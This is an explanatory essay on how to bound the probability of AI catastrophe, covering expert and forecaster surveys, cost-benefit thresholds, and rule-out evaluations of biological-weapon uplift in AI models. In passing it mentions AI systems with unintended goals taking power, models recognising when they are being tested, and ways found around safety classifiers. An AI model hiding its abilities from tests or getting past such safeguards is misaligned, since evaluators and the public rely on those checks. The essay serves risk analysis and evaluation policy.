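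A well-supported upper bound on one step's probability is enough to bound the probability of a whole route, even if the other steps' probabilities are unknown. If Thorstad had strong evidence that step 5 has at most a 0.5 percent chance even after a trillion dollars of damage, the whole route would have at most a 0.5 percent chance, regardless of incentives or the difficulty of alignment. That evidence would have to apply to a world with AI systems far more capable than any people have yet had to contain, and the bound would cover only catastrophes that pass through Carlsmith's six steps.

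## The claim that AI risk is at least one percent

Many people who want precautions against AI skip the multiplication of steps and argue from a single round number:

1. Nobody can justify confidence that the risk of AI wiping out humanity, or permanently taking power from it, is below about 1 percent.
2. A risk of 1 percent is enough to warrant serious precautions.
3. Governments and companies therefore don't need a more exact number before they act.

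In a discussion of *Simplify EA pitches to "Holy shit, x-risk"*, one supporter wrote that a 1 percent chance of extinction in their lifetime, from a problem fewer than 500 people worldwide were working on, "feels totally sufficient" as a reason to work on it.

The first step is an argument from ignorance. Taken literally, the whole argument has no margin for error, because the lower bound on the risk and the threshold for action are both 1 percent. It is much safer if the real threshold is far below 1 percent.

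### Price's case for a low threshold

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the threshold is far lower. The worse a possible failure would be, he writes, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His benchmark is commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI that might destroy humanity. A 1 percent risk is 100,000 times that bound.

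The comparison is loose. A one in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 expected deaths, far more than the expected deaths from the same chance of losing one aircraft, so the acceptable risk might be even lower. On the other hand, AI may bring far larger benefits than a flight, and Price's threshold leaves out what we would give up by taking a precaution.

Price also argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who dismiss the risk. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. With AI, the worse mistake would be to ignore a real danger. He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He says the editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure when leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell were warning of the danger.

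His argument therefore rests on more than ignorance, because he wants decision-makers to listen to the people who know the technology. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, or about one in 68. The engineers' rough estimate was close, though they had no large statistical trials. But they had designed the shuttle, whereas nobody has yet built the AI systems that Russell and others fear.

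### Ord's one in ten

The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next hundred years at one in ten. Ord added that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent.

If that range is right, its low end is three times 1 percent. But a factor of 3 is a narrow range for a probability like this. The low end would be 0.2 percent under the 90 percent range that Mosleh and Feldman found for expert probability estimates.

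Other prominent people have given similar figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team working on AI alignment at Anthropic, said the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk at up to 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25 percent. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios observes that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and an estimate of that kind can't serve as a lower bound.

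### Asking the same people in two ways

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such estimates more systematically. In 2022 it held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6 and 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

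For comparison, the institute asked 912 college graduates the same questions. Their median answers were 5 percent for extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then gave people from the same sample about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

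Neither set of answers looks like a considered belief. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the experiment in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) and suspects that people who give a low percentage often don't distinguish between 2 percent and one in 300,000. He gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at "maybe like 15%".

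The tiny numbers are no more reliable. When the researchers removed the lowest of the examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. The public's figure for extinction from all causes is also hard to believe. Hellman used a rate of one extinction-sized impact in about 100 million years. At that rate, asteroids alone would pose a risk of about 1 in 1.3 million by 2100, more than ten times the public's figure for all causes.

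The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the researchers changed two things at once. They switched from percentages to odds, and they added examples, mostly of rare events. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed separating their effects by asking for percentages after examples of rare events, and for odds after examples of common ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

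Examples can also make an answer more accurate, and they don't always lower it. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez what the chance is that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he gave her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to his answer of around one in 50,000.

At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The effect is probably smaller for people who had already thought about the question, but it would not have to be large to matter here. If the first format had inflated the experts' median of 3 percent by a factor of 4, the corrected median would be below 1 percent.

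### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, one in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

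| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Extinction is a much more extreme outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause and a 6 percent chance of extinction. If the same ratio holds for AI, the new answers imply that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 0.6 percent after slow progress, which is below the 1 percent level, and 3 percent after rapid progress, which is above it.

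The panel does not seem to expect the rapid case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey that spring, the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations only in 2050, assuming it happens this century.

Some surveys with alarming headlines count much smaller harms than extinction as catastrophes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study by researchers at MIT in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10 percent chance of turning catastrophic. The study's definition of a catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion. A large cyberattack could meet that definition without threatening anyone's survival, so the result doesn't help much in judging whether the risk of extinction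 is above 1 percent.

### How the earlier forecasts turned out

Thirty-eight of the shorter-term questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows are about scores on standard tests of AI.

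| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These errors are a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of the risk. In the 2026 survey, the median expert's estimate was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The same factor would raise the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to 1.9 percent. But forecasters who underestimated what AI can do may not have underestimated the harm it will cause. Those who were more accurate on the short-run questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of the long-term risks. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual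 forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. The record so far doesn't show whether 3 percent or 0.38 percent is the better figure.

### Ignorance and the missing reference class

The first step of the argument fails if it rests on ignorance alone. Most people have no idea how likely a supervolcano is to wipe out humanity this century, so by the same reasoning none of them could be confident that the chance is below 1 percent. Yet humanity's long survival implies that the risk from all natural causes is at most about 0.1 percent a century. Someone unaware of that evidence would be wrong to treat 1 percent as a lower bound. AI has no comparable record, so nobody can lower the estimate in the same way, but the lack of a record doesn't show that the risk is high.

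Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and reject all such numbers as a basis for policy. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, the accident records of similar drivers. There is no such class for extinction caused by AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. titotal points out that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably yield a very low risk, but that estimate would apply only to today's AI.

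A well-tested theory could take the place of a reference class. Scientists have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, for example, and can use physics to work out how often larger ones happen and how much damage they would do. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing similar for AI, where the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, so they argue that estimates of the risk are guesswork. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph.

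They also argue that a good record on other questions would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, even under a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident errors.

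Most of that difficulty comes from the set-up. If both forecasters predict the same events, and every event has a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand forecasts are enough under the same rule. Researchers could therefore find out whether someone habitually gives 1 percent to things that are far less likely, for example by asking about unusual causes of death such as bee stings. Karger has begun experiments with questions of this kind. Researchers could not tell from the answers whether someone who judges these risks well also judges AI risk well.

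### What disagreement among experts is worth

Defenders of the argument reply that worry about AI does not come from ignorance alone. Carlsmith and others have described in detail how systems with unintended goals could take power, and many people who build AI find the danger credible. Nobody has given comparable reasons to expect a supervolcano to kill everyone this century. This explains why AI deserves a higher estimate than an arbitrary disaster, but defenders still have to show that the estimate should be at least 1 percent.

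A calculation based on disagreement comes closest to doing so. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Take someone who sides with the sceptics but gives the worried group's figure a probability w of being the right one. Their overall estimate is

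0.25w + 0.001(1 − w)

which exceeds 1 percent once w is above 3.6 percent. To stay below 1 percent, they would have to be more than 96 percent sure that the worried group was wrong. Few people can justify that much confidence about a question on which informed people disagree. This is a better argument for the first step than ignorance.

The result depends on how much risk the worried group's arguments would justify if they were right. If the answer is only 5 percent, the sceptic must give those arguments an 18 percent chance of being right for the sceptic's own estimate to reach 1 percent. The institute also chose the two groups because they disagreed so strongly, and with enough people to choose from, one can find a group with almost any opinion.

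Expert opinion on AI has a similar selection problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been a less typical group.

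Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the tournament did not materially change either side's views. The two groups of 11 spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question, and their views also changed little. They disagreed less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the worried group a 40 percent chance to a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the world's population. The sceptics' figure of 0.1 percent is therefore mostly a claim about risk in this century.

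### Deciding without a reliable number

Price answers the complaint about missing probabilities by arguing that people can't avoid the choice. Doing nothing is also a choice, and anyone who turns down a precaution is acting as if the risk were too low to justify it. This is true, but it doesn't make a guess at the probability reliable. It also applies to both sides, since a government that halts AI development is acting on an implied probability too.

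Unlike Price, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justifying risk estimates on those who want restrictions. They argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial estimates, and they recommend policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. One reader commented that, given the uncertainty, governments should also make sure their policies are helpful if the risk is high. The reader also questioned how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk.

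In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI. The name recalls the story of Arthur Compton's three-in-a-million limit, which has no known calculation behind it. Tegmark's own calculation gave about 90 percent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. The physicists of the 1940s could at least compare rates of energy gain and loss, but an AI company would have to guess many of its inputs, as Carlsmith did. The main benefit of publishing a calculation would therefore be that outsiders could challenge those inputs.

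By contrast, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that policymakers also use ways of describing uncertainty that don't require a probability of catastrophe, because there is so little evidence from which to calculate one.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Whether 1 percent is enough depends on the precaution. Suppose it costs C and removes a share r of the risk, and that a catastrophe would cause a loss of L. If p is the risk without the precaution, the expected benefit is p × r × L, so the precaution pays when

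p > C / (r × L)

L is $8,000 trillion if we count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $1 million, far less than US regulators do. The costs and effects in the table are invented, but they cover a wide range of possible policies.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1% | 0.0125% |
| Strict testing and licensing | $500 billion | 5% | 0.125% |
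| A one-year pause in AI development | $6 trillion | 10% | 0.75% |
| Giving up advanced AI for decades | $1,000 trillion | 50% | 25% |

At a risk of 1 percent, the research is worth 80 times its cost and the testing eight times its cost. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is enough to justify both. Policies like these therefore don't require a closer estimate, provided that the argument's first step holds and the policies work.

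The case for the pause depends on a more precise estimate than it seems to. At a 1 percent risk, the pause is barely worth it, and it would not be if it removed 7 percent of the risk instead of 10. Giving up advanced AI for decades would not be worth it even at Ord's 10 percent, though it would be at the top of his range. The term "serious precautions" covers all of these measures, even though the risk needed to justify them varies by a factor of 2,000.

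If the public's answer of 1 in 30 million were right, none of the policies in the table would be worth its cost. The expected loss would be only about $270 million, so even eliminating the risk entirely would be worth no more than that. Whether the cheapest policy is an obvious bargain or a waste of money therefore depends on which of the two ways the question is asked.

The effect of a precaution can be as uncertain as the risk. In the discussion of *Simplify EA pitches*, another participant replied that a big problem isn't enough without a good plan for reducing it, and that many people in the field think careless action could make things substantially worse. If r is zero or negative, no probability justifies the precaution. The probability p should be the risk without the precaution, but published estimates usually factor in whatever safety work the forecaster already expects. A second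 reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that anyone could separate the risk from that work, since companies have to make their AI controllable anyway to sell it.

### Where Pascal's mugging applies

Critics often compare worry about AI to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a reward so large that, multiplied by its tiny probability, it is worth more than the wallet. A rule that requires people to hand over their wallets in such cases seems flawed.

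The comparison fails if the risk is 1 percent. Governments and companies routinely pay to reduce much smaller risks, and the calculation above counts only the lives of people alive today. The first two precautions would also no longer be worth their cost if the risk turned out to be a thousand times lower, so evidence about the probability can still change the decision. Price rejects the comparison because the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". That is a fair answer only if those claims are roughly right, which has to be shown separately in the first step.

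The objection does apply when someone defends a precaution by raising the stakes instead of supporting the probability. Suppose an analyst also counts 10 million billion future people, each valued at $1 million. The research programme is then worth its cost at any risk above one in 10 billion, and even the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million is over 300 times that. Almost no evidence about AI could change the answer. An advocate who responds to doubts about the 1 percent by saying that one in a billion would be enough is using the stranger's method.

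## Ruling out dangerous AI capabilities with tests of easier tasks

Before each release, an AI company has to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to offer without extra precautions. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone start a pandemic, so developers test it on easier tasks. If the model can't do an easier task that causing the harm requires, it can't cause the harm. This argument puts an upper bound on what the model can do without requiring an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

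Anthropic calls such tests "rule-out" evaluations in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's safety tests. "Rule-in" evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold, are harder to run because they typically involve trials with human participants. Most of the company's tests in 2025 were rule-out evaluations.

### What has to hold

The easier task must be necessary for the harm. This is hard to establish because the model would be working with a person. Anthropic describes the path to a biological weapon as long and prone to failure, often with one or more bottleneck steps. A model that fails the whole sequence could still help a person with the one step they can't manage alone.

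The test must also draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. For Opus 4, Anthropic gave the model software tools, rewrote the model's instructions after failures and, where it could, used a version that does not refuse harmful requests. Even so, the final versions of its models scored higher on one virology task than the versions it had tested. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so it biases the test towards ruling out dangerous capabilities. A tester as cautious as the physicists who studied the ignition of the atmosphere would give the model more help than an attacker would have.

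Finally, the margin must be wide enough to cover any improvement before the next test, including better ways of using the same model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two relevant limitations in its chapter on misaligned models: abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A little probability theory shows what a result is worth. Let D be the event that the model is dangerous. If every dangerous model passes the test, a model that fails is not dangerous, and for a model that passes

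P(D | pass) = P(D) / P(pass)

Suppose that before the test the model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and a 40 percent chance of passing. If every dangerous model would pass, a failure lowers the chance of danger to zero and a pass raises it to 25 percent. If poor elicitation makes one dangerous model in ten fail, a failure lowers the chance of danger only to 1.7 percent. Once nearly every model passes, the test provides almost no information.

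### Claude Opus 4 and the limit of 2.8

Anthropic's threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's policy requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the threshold or that the company has not shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. To forgo those safeguards, the company must therefore show that a model is below the threshold by a margin.

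One test measured how much the model helped people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days. One group had only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had decided beforehand that risk would stay acceptable if the model multiplied the average score by no more than 2.8, and that a factor of 5 would mean significant additional risk.

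The Opus 4 group scored 63 percent on average, 2.53 times the internet group's average of 25 percent. The table compares this and three other results with those of Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time.

| Test | Result that rules the danger out | Result that signals danger | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, gain over the internet alone | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 | 2.53 |
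| First virology task | below 50% | above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | below 50% | above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts, out of 33 | fewer than 27 | 27 or more | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, Opus 4's measured ratio of 2.53 was on the safe side of the limit by a factor of only 1.11. Anthropic reports both averages with a range of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If that range is the spread among participants, groups of this size leave the ratio uncertain by about 20 percent, nearly twice the gap to the limit. If it is the uncertainty of the averages, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both thresholds. Treating 2.53 as ruling out the capability would have been a clear case of hidden precision.

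In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, while stating in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful information. They require a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block legitimate requests. Because these drawbacks were small compared with the harm the company wanted to prevent, it made sense to add the safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous.

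The decision about Sonnet 4 is more debatable. Anthropic ruled out the danger even though both of the model's virology scores fell in the middle range, where the company's own rules required further evaluation. The planning trial supports the decision better. If the stated errors are the spread among participants, the result of 1.70 is about two and a half standard errors below the limit. But Anthropic had tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one.

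Progress between models was also large compared with the margins. Opus 4's factor was about two thirds higher than the 1.53 of the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Another two-thirds increase would bring even Sonnet 4's factor of 1.70 to the limit.

Anthropic also ruled out the next level of danger, substantial help to state weapons programmes. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company's policy did not publicly define the corresponding safety level, though the company had promised in 2023 to define it before releasing a model like Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The system card describes the threat but calls the company's work on it preliminary, and an upper bound on a model's capabilities can't settle much while the level it has to stay below is vague.

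### What a pass shows

In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests of eight developers. They concluded that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is "highly ambiguous". Models had quickly reached top scores on most of the public question sets. On one test of practical virology problems, experts average 22.1 percent in their own specialities, and even Sonnet 3.7 had scored higher.

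Being able to answer questions about laboratory work doesn't mean someone can do it. Ho and Berg discuss two obstacles that written tests barely measure: skills learned only through hands-on practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They think sceptics may overstate both, since virologists don't single out manual skill as the main barrier and many people already have access to laboratories. They found no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought nobody could rule it out, so they considered Anthropic's decision largely justified.

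They also noticed that the planning trial could rule out a danger but could hardly confirm one. The internet group scored 25 percent, and five times that is 125 percent. If scores stop at 100 percent, no model could have raised that group's score more than fourfold, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw gain of 0.8, would also be out of reach if it means 80 percentage points.

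Some direct evidence from the planning trial was reassuring. Every participant, with or without AI, made at least one critical mistake, so a plan can earn 63 percent from a grader and still not work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with physical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

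The main outcome was completion of a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the set (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models didn't triple the completion rate, but it can't rule out that they doubled it. The top of the interval corresponds to a completion rate of about 17 percent with AI.

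That upper limit is just below Anthropic's 2.8, but it is based on the share of people who finish, while Anthropic's number is based on the average quality of a written plan. The limit also depends on very few people. By a rough calculation, three more successes in the AI group would have raised it to about 4. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and they estimate that the trial had only a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success.

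Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the data, they combined all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

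Participants in the laboratory trial could also use Opus 4, which multiplied scores by 2.53 in the written planning trial. In the laboratory, the central estimates for the whole set of models were factors of 0.79 and 1.42. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The laboratory result does not quite exclude a factor of 2.53, but it fits the view that a good score on a written test overstates how much a beginner gains in practice.

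The trial does not provide an upper bound on the danger from AI today. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A determined person might get more out of the same models, and later models are much better. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. However, they gave participants a working laboratory and left out the problem of obtaining materials, so finishing the tasks was far easier than making a weapon.

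### Forecasts of the yearly risk

Experts have also estimated how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI passed one of the easier tests. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely people are to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in a given year. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but it rose to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it in 2025.

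Mosleh and Feldman's data on expert probability estimates suggest that the absolute numbers in such a forecast are very uncertain. The fivefold increase may be more reliable, because an expert who overestimates both numbers by the same factor still gets the ratio right. But it depends on the assumption that a model that passes the test gives real help in a laboratory.

The laboratory trial casts some doubt on that assumption. Its participants had access to o3, and their completion rate almost certainly did not rise fivefold. The two results can both be right, because the yearly risk also depends on how many people try, how much AI helps people who already have training, and later models. Before the trial ended, a separate panel of experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which overestimated the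 AI group's success by a factor of five.

The forecast can be far off and still support requiring safeguards. An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If the true increase is only a tenth of that, it still means at least 120. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the yearly risk back down to 0.4 percent. Whether companies should withhold such models is harder to decide, because that would also mean giving up their benefits to medicine.

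### The judgements of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic's models had passed many of the easier tests. *Section 2*, a summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's new policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to make a novel weapon.

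Anthropic has stopped trying to rule out CB-1 for its strongest models. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached this lower threshold, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 does the same for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now makes the upper-bound argument for CB-2 instead, but that argument is also getting weaker. In June, in the system card *Claude Fable 5*, it placed its new model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

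*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Anthropic's judgement relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. In one automated test, the human participants received an estimated 2 to 10 times more resources than the model, so the model's score may understate its ability. Anthropic disclosed no independent check of these results, although it had let outsiders examine the model for other risks.

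In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert teams used the model on demanding research problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model searched the literature and analysed data very well, but often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

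Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about each of these system cards, agrees with the decision and thinks there is only a small chance that this modest improvement crossed the line, but he doubts the method. He expects that someone will one day find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". In February he had already written, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Anthropic's process for such decisions was "breaking down".

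He also asks what higher number would have led Anthropic to a different decision. In 2025 the planning trial had a limit of 2.8, so outsiders could see that Opus 4 was too close to it. Feasibility has no stated limit, so nobody can calculate the margin for a score of 3 out of 10, even though it looks low. The time saved grew by a factor of 1.8 from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2. If feasibility starts to improve at a similar rate, the score would rise from 3 to above 5 with the next model and above 9 with the one after.

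### Relying on safeguards instead

Once a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to limit the risk another way, usually by keeping the ability away from people who would misuse it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos.

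An upper bound on the risk then depends on how often someone gets past the safeguards, which is also hard to establish. Tests of the classifiers for Opus 4 found a few ways around them that might have worked, which Anthropic says it could fix. Such failures are strongly correlated because anyone who finds a reliable method can share it. Counting the individual attempts that the classifiers block is therefore a poor way to estimate the chance that all of them fail together.

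A bound on one company's models also doesn't cover its competitors' models, and someone looking for help with a weapon can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial measuring how much its model helps people. Ho and Berg found that four of the eight developers they reviewed had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.
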